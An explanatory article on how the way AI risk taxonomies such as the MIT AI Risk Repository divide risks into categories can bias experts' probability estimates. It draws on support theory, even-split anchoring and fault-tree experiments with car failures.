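# How the granularity of AI risk taxonomies biases expert judgments of likelihood

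## What an AI risk taxonomy is and how it can shape a probability

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the possible harms of artificial intelligence into named categories, often on several levels. Companies use these taxonomies to review products, regulators borrow their vocabulary, and researchers give them to experts and ask for probabilities. Whoever writes a taxonomy must decide how finely to divide each area of risk. They may split unfair treatment into several categories and put weapons in just one, or the reverse. This level of detail is called granularity, and it is measured by the number of categories listed in an area.

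Psychologists have found that granularity often affects how likely people judge a danger to be, although it has no bearing on how likely the danger is. People tend to assign more total probability to a danger when its parts are listed separately than when they judge it as a whole. They also hardly notice when causes are missing from a list. Most of this research is not about AI, so applying it to AI experts is largely an inference.

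### The MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is a widely cited taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. It takes 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, keeping the original wording as far as possible, and classifies them in two ways. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy groups risks by the kind of hazard or harm, using seven domains divided into 24 subdomains.

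| Domain | Subdomains | What the subdomains cover |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks |
| Misinformation | 2 | false information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
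| Human-computer interaction | 2 | overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

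The numbers in the middle column do not measure danger, since Slattery and colleagues recorded no likelihoods or severities. They began with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas, and tried to fit the collected risks into it. When risks did not fit, they added or reworded categories until the list could hold all the relevant ones. They acknowledge that the starting framework acts as a "lens", so a different starting point might well have produced different categories.

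The subdomains also vary in breadth. One covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while two separate subdomains cover systems that treat a group unfairly and systems that work less accurately for that group.

A threat model is an account of how a particular harm would come about, from cause to damage. In a threat model for a biological attack, someone might ask an AI system for help with a pathogen, receive correct instructions, obtain the materials, produce the agent and release it. Slattery and colleagues adapted the Causal Taxonomy from a 2016 scheme by Yampolskiy, whose "pathways" loosely resemble threat models. Each pathway is a set of conditions, such as a person deliberately using a deployed language model to produce fake news. These conditions describe where a harm starts but not the steps that follow.

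The categories of a taxonomy are alternatives, so their probabilities add if the categories don't overlap. The steps of a threat model must all succeed, so their probabilities multiply, with each one estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. If nobody adjusts the other figures, an extra category can only raise the sum, while an extra step can only lower the product.

Engineers use a related tool called a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. A category in a taxonomy can also be called a branch. Many fault trees and questionnaires end with a residual category for everything not listed, with a name such as "all other problems".

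### Catalogue, answer form and headings for effort

People put a taxonomy to three different uses, and granularity could do a different kind of damage in each.

The simplest use of a taxonomy is as a catalogue of what might go wrong. Readers may then mistake the number of entries for the size of a problem, or assume the list is complete. When MIT's AI risk repository launched, AI systems were the listed cause of 51% of its risks and humans of 34%, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. In the 2026 version, the shares are 42% and 38%. The database had grown in the meantime, and such shares depend on which risks other authors chose to write down.

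The unit of counting also matters. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* rates individual AI incidents on 13 types of harm, so someone who judged by its counts alone would miss harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers.

A taxonomy can also serve as an answer form. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people, and a ready-made list of risks is a convenient basis for one. In the longer preprint of *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) suggested combining the taxonomy with expert ratings to set priorities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the 24 subdomains. Granularity could change the probabilities experts give, in ways that depend on the form's layout. If experts must divide 100 points among the categories, splitting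 one danger into several categories can draw points away from the others. If they give each category its own probability, the extra categories can raise the total without lowering the other probabilities.

Finally, organisations use the categories to allocate effort. Slattery and colleagues recommend using the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, and using both taxonomies to structure safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough) and inform the allocation of resources. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database contains more than 2,200 countermeasures from 47 frameworks, each coded by the risk it addresses, among other things.

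This use can skew the outcome even if no one holds a mistaken probability. A team that spends one afternoon on each subdomain will spend six on socioeconomic and environmental harm, two on misinformation, and none on a danger the taxonomy doesn't list, whatever its members think about likelihood. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) similarly argue that human choices about what to name and measure shape which harms receive priority. Their paper is a commentary on public debate and does not measure the effect.

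There are also good reasons to use a detailed taxonomy. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT research group behind the repository, told ITPro that a comprehensive checklist should help his team notice when everyone concentrates on one type of risk and overlooks others of similar importance. People without a written list rely on a mental one, which is probably shorter. A fine taxonomy may therefore draw attention to some neglected risks while causing people to neglect others.

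### When the parts must add up to the whole

Probability theory supplies a standard against which to check an answer form. Suppose an event A consists of parts A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ. The parts exclude each other, meaning that no two can happen together, and they leave nothing out. Then

P(A) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

This is the additivity rule. If someone splits A₁ into two exclusive parts, the probabilities of those parts must sum to P(A₁), so the total doesn't change. A person whose probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability, therefore gives the same total whether there are three parts or thirty.

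With overlapping parts the simple sum fails, because it counts the shared cases more than once. For two events the correct formula is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

When two risks each have a probability of 20%, the chance that at least one occurs is 40% if they cannot both occur, 36% if they are independent, and 20% if they always occur together.

Categories in AI risk taxonomies often overlap. Slattery and colleagues state that their domains are not mutually exclusive. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits under both "Misinformation" and "Malicious actors and misuse". They assigned each such risk to the single most relevant category in their database, but this does not make the underlying events mutually exclusive. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone synthesise a bioweapon, which plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

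The definitions also mix causes with effects. For example, a company racing its rivals under weak regulation might release a system that pursues its own goals and has dangerous capabilities, leading to a disaster. Four of the 24 subdomains describe that one disaster.

Sharper definitions would remove only part of the difficulty, because events in clearly distinct categories can still both happen. A devastating cyberattack and a collapse in employment, for example, could occur within the same five years.

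An expert's probabilities for the categories in a risk taxonomy can sum to more than 100% without any error in judgment, because catastrophes can occur in more than one category. Suppose an expert gives each of 24 categories a 10% chance of catastrophe. The sum is 240%, so the expected number of categories with a catastrophe is 2.4. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 92% if the categories were independent, and 10% if catastrophe occurred either in all of them or in none. To detect an inconsistency, a researcher has to ask about the same event both as a whole and divided into parts, or make the categories mutually exclusive, for instance by asking for the main cause.

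A category such as "governance failure" also has no probability until someone specifies what event would count as one and by what date it would have to occur. Taxonomies seldom do this. Slattery and colleagues found that only eight of the 65 documents the repository covered by March 2025 explicitly defined "risk".

### Splitting and omission: the missed flight

An everyday example with invented figures shows the two effects. Someone asks a colleague how likely a friend is to miss a morning flight, and the colleague answers 10%. Another colleague estimates the probability of her missing it for each possible main cause: oversleeping, trouble on the way, a forgotten passport, the security queue, or anything else. The answers are 3%, 5%, 2%, 3% and 2%, which sum to 15%.

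A missed flight has only one main cause, so the probabilities of the different causes should add up to the probability of missing the flight. Psychologists use "unpacking" to mean describing an event by naming its parts instead of using one general label. They use "subadditivity" to mean that people judge the whole event less probable than the sum of the probabilities they give to its separate parts. Two colleagues might give different answers simply because they disagree, so experimenters compare groups of people instead of individuals.

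The mismatch does not show which total is more accurate. The detailed question may have reminded the second colleague of a security queue that the first forgot. If so, 15% may be nearer the truth. Or the second colleague may have given each line a percentage point or two merely because it was listed. Anyone can look up how often passengers miss flights, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

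Leaving causes off the list can also distort the probabilities people assign. Asked why the friend missed her flight, a colleague who sees the full list answers 25% for oversleeping, 30% for trouble on the way, 10% for the passport, 25% for the security queue and 10% for anything else. A shorter list leaves out the passport and the queue. Those causes are still possible, so "anything else" should rise from 10% to 45%. If people who see the short list put it at only 20%, they have shifted the other 25 points to oversleeping and trouble on the way. Pruning bias is this failure to move the probability of removed branches into the residual category.

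Both effects are examples of partition dependence, in which judged probabilities change with how the possibilities are divided. One possible cause is that people start from an ignorance prior, which gives each of n listed categories the same probability, 1/n. With five explanations for the missed flight, "trouble on the way" starts at 20%. Splitting it into traffic, a cancelled train and a flat tyre makes seven explanations, three of which are trouble on the way, so its starting probability rises to 43%.

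The same exercise works on the MIT list if respondents must divide 100 points among the categories. An even split over the seven domains gives each about 14%. An even split over the 24 subdomains gives misinformation a total of 8% and socioeconomic and environmental harm 25%, even though nobody has learned anything new about either. Experts know a good deal and will not answer so mechanically, but they may start near the even split and adjust too little.

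Omissions may be harder to spot on this list because the Domain Taxonomy has no "Other" category. The Causal Taxonomy has an "Other" option for each of its factors, but that option is mostly used for risks whose cause, intent or timing is mixed or unclear, and it was not meant for dangers missing from the list. An expert who fears a route to catastrophe that fits none of the 24 descriptions must put it under the nearest heading or leave it out.

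### Probabilities and attention

A taxonomy's granularity could affect the probabilities experts give, and it could also affect attention, meaning what people study, monitor and fund. Either effect could occur without the other. For example, a foundation's staff could hold sensible probabilities and still allocate grants one taxonomy entry at a time, or experts' probabilities could change with a questionnaire's layout without changing any budget.

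Some routes to AI catastrophe are broad and loosely described, such as a gradual loss of human control over institutions that come to depend on AI. These routes are hard to divide into categories, so a taxonomy may give them one vague line or none while listing many well-defined harms. If splitting and omitting categories affects experts as it affects the colleagues in the example, experts would assign these routes less probability on any form that has them divide a fixed number of points among categories. Organisations that work from a checklist would also put less effort into addressing them.

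## Theories of why listing more categories changes a judgment

Psychologists disagree about why changing only the list of categories changes a judged probability. Some attribute the shift to the evidence that a description brings to mind, others to the number of lines on the form or to a habit of reading general labels too narrowly. Any of these could explain why two colleagues put the chance of a missed flight at 10% and 15%. The explanations differ on which AI risk forms would distort experts' answers, and on whether a longer list makes those answers better or worse. The psychologists who proposed them studied topics such as college majors, causes of death and the weather rather than AI.

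### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. They call such a description a hypothesis. Each hypothesis A has a support value, s(A), which stands for the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The evidence may be solid, such as a known homicide rate, or it may be an impression, such as how closely a student resembles the stereotype of an engineer. When exactly one of two hypotheses must be true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

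P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The distortion comes from how support behaves as a description gets more detailed. Suppose A consists of two parts, A₁ and A₂, which cannot both happen. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the rule as

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The general label is on the left, a single description that names both parts is in the middle, and the two parts judged one at a time are on the right. Support cannot decrease from left to right.

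In an example with invented numbers, an expert estimates how likely misuse and loss of control each are to be the main cause of an AI catastrophe, assuming it must be one or the other. Both labels have a support of 6, so each gets 50%. If the form describes misuse as "a cyberattack, a biological attack, mass surveillance or large-scale fraud", and its support rises to 8, loss of control drops to 6/14, or 43%. If the form instead lists the four kinds of misuse on separate lines, and each has a support of 3, their total support is 12. Loss of control then drops to 6/18, or 33%, although the expert has learned nothing new about it.

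Koehler and colleagues suggest two mechanisms behind the growth in support. One is recall, in which the longer description reminds the expert of something, perhaps fraud, that the word "misuse" did not bring to mind. The other is salience, in which even an expert who already had fraud in mind may give it more weight after reading it on the page. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) helps to separate the two by comparing "Joe will fly to Miami this year" with a version that says he will fly there for business or for pleasure. Hardly anyone forgets that people travel for both reasons, so any extra support for the longer version presumably comes from salience.

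Both mechanisms depend on a more basic claim, which is that people do not judge a broad category by going through its members and adding them up. They form one overall impression of it. This is bad news for residual categories. Brenner and Koehler take the example of five films nominated for an Oscar. Someone who judges the chances of one film weighs it against "not this film", and the four rivals blur into a single impression that has less support than the four would have separately. In symbols,

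s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D) + s(E)),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If w is 1, nothing gets lost. If w is 0.5, the rivals lose half their support.

When people rate every film in this way, each film's probability is inflated because the others are blurred together, and the five probabilities add up to more than 100%. Likewise, in the AI example with w at 0.5, an expert who rates the five causes one by one gives loss of control 50% and each kind of misuse 29%, for a total of 164%. This total is inconsistent because only one cause can be the main one, whereas probabilities can validly sum to more than 100% when several catastrophes can all occur. A simple preference for whatever the question mentions does not explain the excess. Brenner and Koehler point out that when people weigh one single hypothesis against another, the two answers typically do sum to 100%.

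The weight w need not be constant. Koehler and colleagues proposed that it falls as the hypothesis in question gets stronger:

w = 1 − b × s(A), with b greater than 0.

Brenner and Koehler illustrate the intuition with an election. A person judging a popular incumbent's chances may think about why the incumbent could lose, such as a shady business deal, without considering the case for each challenger. When judging an outsider's chances, the same person is more likely to consider each rival in turn. Similarly, an AI expert who is convinced that misuse is the main danger might ask what could prevent misuse without considering the evidence for other dangers.

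Evidence in favour of every hypothesis at once therefore makes the excess larger, which Koehler and colleagues call the enhancement effect. For four equally supported hypotheses with b set at 0.1, the separate ratings sum to 108% if each hypothesis has a support of 1, and to 160% if each has a support of 5. AI research produces a lot of this kind of evidence. For example, a much more capable AI system strengthens the case for cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control together. Experts may be right to raise the probability that each will happen. The probabilities that each will be the *main* cause of a catastrophe cannot all go up, but under this model experts who rated them separately would raise them all anyway.

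### Starting from an even split

In the rival account, the number of categories matters more than their wording. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start from the ignorance prior, which splits probability evenly across the listed categories, and then adjust too little for what they know. Earlier researchers had attributed such effects to listed events coming to mind more easily, to vague category names, or to respondents guessing what the questioner wanted. Fox and Clemen argue that these explanations cannot account for all of the effect.

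Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, express the idea as a weighted average of the even split and the person's own evidence. In a simple form,

reported P = λ(1/n) + (1 − λ)q.

Here n is the number of categories, q is the share that the person's evidence supports, and λ is the strength of the pull towards an even split. A person with λ = 0 reports q, while a person with λ = 1 ignores the evidence and divides the points equally.

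Suppose someone thinks misuse and loss of control are equally likely to be the main cause of a catastrophe, and λ is 0.3. On a form with two categories, each gets 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 0.5, which is 50%. The even split and the belief agree, so the pull has no effect. Now the form divides misuse into four categories, making five in all. Loss of control gets

0.3 × 1/5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.06 + 0.35 = 0.41.

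The four kinds of misuse share the other 59%, so the expert's answer has changed from 50/50 to 59/41 even though the expert's belief has not changed.

In this formula, the first few splits lower the estimate most. With two misuse categories, the judged probability of loss of control would fall to 45%, with four to 41%, and with twenty-three only to 36%. It can't fall below 35%, the part that comes from the person's own evidence.

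People start from an even split across the possibilities they have in mind, and a question's wording can change those possibilities even without a printed list. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, describe two questions about next week's weather. People tend to think of two outcomes and start from 1/2 when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day, but to think of seven days and start from 1/7 when asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday. Ding and Feldman repeated several earlier experiments with questions like these and mostly found the effect again, though it was weaker. By the same logic, people should give loss of control a higher probability when asked "Will loss of control cause more harm than every other AI risk?" than when asked "Which AI risk will cause the most harm?", although the outcome is the same.

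Knowledge should weaken the pull toward an even split, since people who know more have more reason to move away from it. Fox and Clemen found that it did, but they also found the effect among leading experts in decision analysis, whose profession includes drawing up such questions. An AI researcher's expertise may therefore reduce λ without bringing it to zero. Expertise in AI also doesn't guarantee knowledge of how likely an AI catastrophe is, which nobody has been able to learn from experience.

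Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, offers a different reason for the same pull. People in this model have a settled private belief, but they also want to remain noncommittal, and an even split is the least committal answer available. Their report is a compromise between the two. The compromise works out as

reported P = qᵃ / (sum of qᵃ over all the categories),

where the exponent a is 1 for someone who reports the private belief faithfully and 0 for someone who gives an even split. (Suleymanov writes the exponent as λ, which runs in the opposite direction from the λ above.) With a at 0.7, the person in the example moves from 50/50 to 60/40 when misuse becomes four categories. That is almost the same as 59/41.

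Suleymanov also shows that this formula is a special case of support theory, with qᵃ as the support for each category. When respondents divide 100 points among the categories, a researcher therefore can't tell from the points alone whether they reflect a pull towards the even split or a growth in support.

The weighted average and the exponent give different results on long lists. If loss of control had one line and misuse had 23, the weighted average would give misuse 64%, and the exponent would give it 72%. Either formula, if fitted to a form with five categories, could therefore be badly wrong for a form with 24.

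### Reading a label narrowly

Both accounts so far imply that splitting a category will raise its total or leave it unchanged. In some experiments, splitting lowered the total. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Under support theory, the longer description should have at least as much support.

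Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, propose that people understand a category through its typical members. When told that someone died of "a disease", people think of common causes of death such as cancer or heart disease. If the question names cirrhosis, they think about cirrhosis instead. In support theory, a named example is added to those a person already had in mind, but in this narrow-reading account it may replace them.

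Naming typical members of a category should not change its estimated likelihood, because people were already thinking of them. Naming an atypical member should lower the estimate if the evidence for that member is weak and raise it if the evidence is strong. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that typical examples had no effect and atypical ones lowered estimates.

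Hadjichristidis and colleagues also tested whether having an odd example fresh in memory was enough to change people's estimates. Estimates did not change when people had merely studied the example beforehand in a list of words. They changed only when the example was part of the question. This counts against any explanation that relies on recall alone.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that support theory could still hold if people sometimes average the support for the examples they have in mind instead of adding it. Suppose an expert thinks of two typical kinds of misuse, each with a support of 6, and the form then mentions a far-fetched one with a support of 1. The sum rises from 12 to 13, but the average falls from 6 to about 4.3. The researchers suspect that people add when they think about how often things happen, and average when they judge how well a case fits a description.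 Experts can't count past AI catastrophes, so they may well judge by how plausible a story sounds, and a few weak stories could then lower their estimate for the whole category.

The variety of the examples also matters. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, found that people gave higher probabilities when the named examples were varied than when they were similar, even when the examples were equally typical and equally likely. For instance, people gave a higher probability to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Neither support theory nor the narrow-reading account explains this, and the researchers tried without success to explain it by what people could recall.

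Adding detail can also lower an event's judged likelihood by making the event harder to take in. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely, and that estimates are most likely to drop when the details were already easy to call to mind. AI experts know most of the dangers that a form would list, so the extra detail gives them more to read but few useful reminders. A longer description might therefore lower their estimates where it would raise a layperson's.

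### Where the accounts disagree about AI risk forms

The table sets out how the estimate for "misuse" should respond to changes in a form.

| Change to the form | Support theory | Even split | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name familiar examples on the "misuse" line | rises or stays | stays | stays |
| Name strange, unlikely examples on the "misuse" line | rises or stays | stays | falls |
| Give four kinds of misuse their own lines, with 100 points to divide | rises or stays | rises | no clear prediction |

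Naming examples without adding lines is the most informative of these changes because it keeps the number of categories the same. If familiar examples raised experts' estimates, the likely cause would be recall or salience. A pull towards an even split would be the better explanation if estimates rose only when new lines were added. The boldest prediction of the narrow-reading account is that naming a strange pathway can lower an estimate. A form that illustrated "loss of control" with a machine turning the planet into paperclips might get a lower estimate than a form that gave only the label, while one that used the example of companies handing more and more decisions to software might not.

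Suleymanov notes that people who rate events separately seem to judge each one against its own absence, unless the instructions require the answers to sum to 100%. Every question then has two outcomes, so the even split is 1/2 however long the list is. With λ at 0.3, an expert who believes that a risk has a 2% chance of being the main cause would report about 16% when asked about it alone, but under 3% when dividing 100 points among 24 categories. These numbers are only illustrative, and few experts would shift their answers that far. But separate questions could still inflate small probabilities a great deal, and many AI forms ask for small probabilities.

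Support theory and the even-split account both imply that splitting misuse can raise the total of its separate ratings, so a higher total would fit either one. A better test would compare experts who know different amounts. The pull towards an even split should weaken as experts know more, while support theory's enhancement effect should strengthen if what they know is mostly reasons to worry about every category. For example, someone who has read a detailed scenario for each of 24 risks has reasons to worry about all of them, but may be no better at judging which is most likely.

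The size of a residual category offers another test, because only the even-split account allows it to come out too large. Suppose a form adds "any other cause" to 24 listed risks, and the expert believes that unlisted causes should get 30%. With λ at 0.3, the pull towards 1/25 lowers the answer to about 22%. If instead the unlisted causes lose half their support by being lumped together, the answer is also too low, at about 18%. But if the expert believes that unlisted causes should get only 1%, the pull towards an even split raises the answer to about 2%, while the loss of support lowers it to about 0.5%.

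Experts could also underestimate the residual category by reading it too narrowly, an effect that neither calculation captures. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai considered whether people who have read "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague" take "some other European city" to mean another city in Eastern Europe. They found such narrowing for a few of their categories, but it did not explain their main result. An expert who has just read 24 well-defined harms might likewise take "any other cause" to mean another well-defined harm. A slow and diffuse loss of human influence would then add nothing to the expert's estimate for the residual, because the expert never thought of it.

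### Which answer is the mistaken one

Although psychologists call these effects biases, a mismatch between judgments made with short and long lists doesn't by itself show that the short list gives the correct answer. If one group of experts puts misuse at 50% and a comparable group puts it at 59% when the category is split into narrower ones, at least one figure is wrong, and both may be.

The cause of the discrepancy gives some guidance on which estimate is more accurate. If the long form worked as a reminder, as the security queue may have done for the second colleague, it may have corrected an estimate that was too low. If it worked through salience, the more accurate estimate is harder to identify, because experts had the same possibilities in mind both times but weighed them differently. They may have given the listed possibilities too much weight on the long form, or too little when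 a general label covered them. Support theory describes how people weigh evidence but doesn't specify how much weight it deserves.

A pull towards an even split looks more like a plain mistake, since the number of lines on a form is not evidence about the risks. Even so, the longer form can give the more accurate answer. Suppose an expert's evidence supports 80% for misuse and 20% for loss of control, with λ at 0.3 as before. On the form with two categories, misuse gets 0.15 + 0.56, or 71%. On the form with five, it gets 0.24 + 0.56, or exactly 80%. The five-category form distorted a 50/50 belief but leaves this one unchanged, because misuse has four of the five lines and the evidence also supports 80%. In general, the error is λ times the difference between a danger's share of the lines and the probability the evidence supports. A form would cause no distortion of this kind if each danger's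 share of the lines matched its probability, but designing that form would require already knowing the probabilities.

Judgments about coin tosses can be checked because the correct probabilities are known. Suleymanov reanalysed the answers of 308 students who estimated how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. When the form offered "0 to 4", "5" and "6 to 10", the average answers were almost exactly a third each, while the correct probabilities are about 38%, 25% and 38%. When the form had five categories, with 4, 5 and 6 heads listed separately, the correct probabilities matched the answers better than an even split did, so the extra detail did not make these students rely more on the number of categories. The strength of the bias towards an even split also varied between forms, so a value of λ measured on one AI questionnaire may not hold for another.

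Peer Community In, a service that reviews research papers, warns in its recommendation of Ding and Feldman's study that these effects can leave even partly informed people with inconsistent and poorly calibrated probabilities. Researchers can detect inconsistency by comparing answers on two forms. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Measuring calibration requires a long record of outcomes, which does not exist for AI catastrophes.

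The two groups of experts may also have answered different questions. If an expert takes "misuse" to mean attacks by criminals and gives a sensible probability for that, the problem is an unclear label rather than an error of judgment. In their 2001 study, Hadjichristidis and colleagues tried to prevent such misunderstandings by spelling out the alternative each time, as in hating some types of pets "as opposed to loving all pets". That works less well for a vague term. An expert asked about "misuse, as opposed to no misuse" must still decide whether a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens is misusing it.

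Respondents may have a good reason to let the list influence them. Someone who knows little about AI might assume that whoever wrote the form gave misuse four lines because specialists consider it especially dangerous. That inference would be fair if people who write such forms gave more lines to likelier dangers. But Slattery and colleagues did not divide the MIT taxonomy by likelihood, so an expert who took its six subdomains of socioeconomic harm as a sign of probability would be mistaken.

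## Experiments in which branches were removed or split

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the possible reasons a car fails to start and varied its structure. People hardly noticed when whole branches were missing, and they left too little room for "anything else". They gave a branch more importance when the diagram presented it as two branches. Extra detail inside the branches had only small effects.

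### A car that fails to start

The full tree had six named branches and a residual category, "all other problems". Each named branch listed specific faults, such as lights left on, corroded terminals and cold weather for the battery. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces the instructions, which asked students to think of 100 trips delayed because the engine would not start and estimate how many of those delays each branch caused. The answers had to sum to 100. The instructions stated that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

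One group of students saw the full tree. Another saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief (vandalism and pranks), and a third saw one without the branches for the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. The researchers later gave the full tree and the first of the short trees to professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table gives the average answers in percent.

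| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | Students, no battery, fuel or engine | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
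| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| *What "all other" should have been* | – | 46.8 | 61.1 | – | 44.1 |
| *Number of people* | 93 | 29 | 26 | 13 | 16 |

For the first short tree, the residual should have included the three missing branches and totaled 46.8% (19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8), but the students gave it 14.0%.

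Someone who did not notice that the starting and ignition systems were missing would keep the remaining four categories in their old proportions and scale them up to 100%. That gives the battery 43.2%, fuel 31.6%, other engine problems 12.4% and "all other problems" 12.8%. The students' average answers were almost the same, at 43.2%, 30.9%, 11.6% and 14.0%. The students whose tree had no battery branch did slightly better. They gave "all other problems" 22.7%, compared with 16.7% if they had ignored the missing branch completely, but the correct figure was 61.1%.

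People also judged the tree to be about as complete when large sections were missing as when none were. Slovic and colleagues found the same neglect in a follow-up. People who saw a short tree in that study also thought a starting failure from any cause was less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

Together the two errors can raise the estimate for a listed cause while lowering the estimate for unlisted ones. Suppose people with the full tree expect 10 failures in 1,000 mornings and people with the first short tree expect 8 (both totals are invented). With the students' shares, expected battery failures rise from 2.6 to 3.5, while expected failures from the causes the short tree omits fall from 4.7 to 1.1. An expert with a short list of AI dangers could likewise come to think a listed danger more likely than before, but catastrophe less likely overall.

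Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but their figures suggest that experience helped somewhat. Students who saw the full tree assigned 39.0 points to the branches missing from the other version, so the residual should have grown by that amount when those branches were removed. It grew by 6.2 points, or about 16% of the missing probability. For the mechanics, it grew by 15.5 of 38.1 points, or 41%, which means that more than half of the missing probability still went to the remaining branches. With only 29 mechanics in the two groups, it is uncertain how large the improvement was, or whether there was one.

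### Two answer lines or one longer description

Splitting a branch and adding detail to it can produce much the same text, but splitting requires more estimates. A driver gives one figure for the battery even if fourteen causes are listed under that branch, but gives two if "dead battery" and "bad battery connections" are separate branches. Fischhoff and colleagues found that this kind of split raises the perceived importance of the whole.

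The small effects of added detail fit the even-split account fairly well, but they don't refute support theory. Most drivers already know that headlights drain a battery, so a printed reminder may have added little support. Fox and Clemen later treated pruning bias as a form of partition dependence.

The result suggests that separate answer categories on AI risk forms should matter more than longer lists of examples within a category. If experts respond as the students did, it should make little difference whether a form lists three examples or thirty under the MIT taxonomy's single heading for cyberattacks and weapons. Replacing that heading with separate lines for malware, autonomous weapons, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons should make much more difference. If respondents divided 100 points evenly, the single heading would get about 4 points. The five lines replacing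 it, in a list that now has 28 entries, would get about 18 points in total. Experts would not follow the even split that closely, but the change would still affect their answers unless they resisted the even split completely.

Surveys with the same headings but different explanatory notes are therefore also easier to compare than surveys with different headings, no matter how similar their subjects are.

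Detail may matter more for AI than it did for cars. Everybody in the experiment had some idea why cars fail, whereas a specialist in computer vision may never have considered how an AI system could help someone acquire a pathogen, so an example could tell them something new. Strange examples could also lower an estimate, as they did in the experiments by Hadjichristidis and colleagues. A team that uses the taxonomy as a checklist may well spend longer on a heading with thirty examples, even if the examples leave its probability unchanged.

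### Forgotten causes and relabelled causes

Slovic and colleagues explained the neglect by availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They wrote that what was out of sight was "effectively out of mind". For example, "ignition system" makes people think of spark plugs, while "all other problems" brings up nothing in particular.

But people could also give the residual category too little weight without forgetting anything. A driver whose tree has no battery branch may remember flat batteries and count them under "starting system", because a starter motor cannot turn without a charged battery. The researchers would then calculate that the driver had neglected the battery, when the driver had only redefined one of the remaining categories. Hirt and Castellan studied this possibility in a 1988 paper that Fox and Clemen cite in *Subjective probability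 assessment in decision analysis*.

The car data give some idea of how much redefinition could explain. If every student without a battery branch had deliberately counted every battery fault under starting or ignition, the correct residual would fall by 26.4 points, from 61.1% to 34.7%. Even under this generous assumption, the students' estimate of 22.7% was 12 points too low. Redefinition could close that gap only if they also moved many fuel and engine faults to branches where they fit less well.

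People may also trust whoever made the tree to have included every important cause. If so, their low estimate for the residual branch is a reasonable inference from a misleading tree.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees*, tested all three explanations. To isolate availability, they separately observed which causes people came up with for a fault. To measure ambiguity, they observed how people sorted causes into categories. They also varied the credibility of the tree's cover story. Availability was a broad source of error. Ambiguity added to the error wherever a tree's designers could not eliminate unclear causes or categories. Credibility explained none of the missing probability, even though people had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like.

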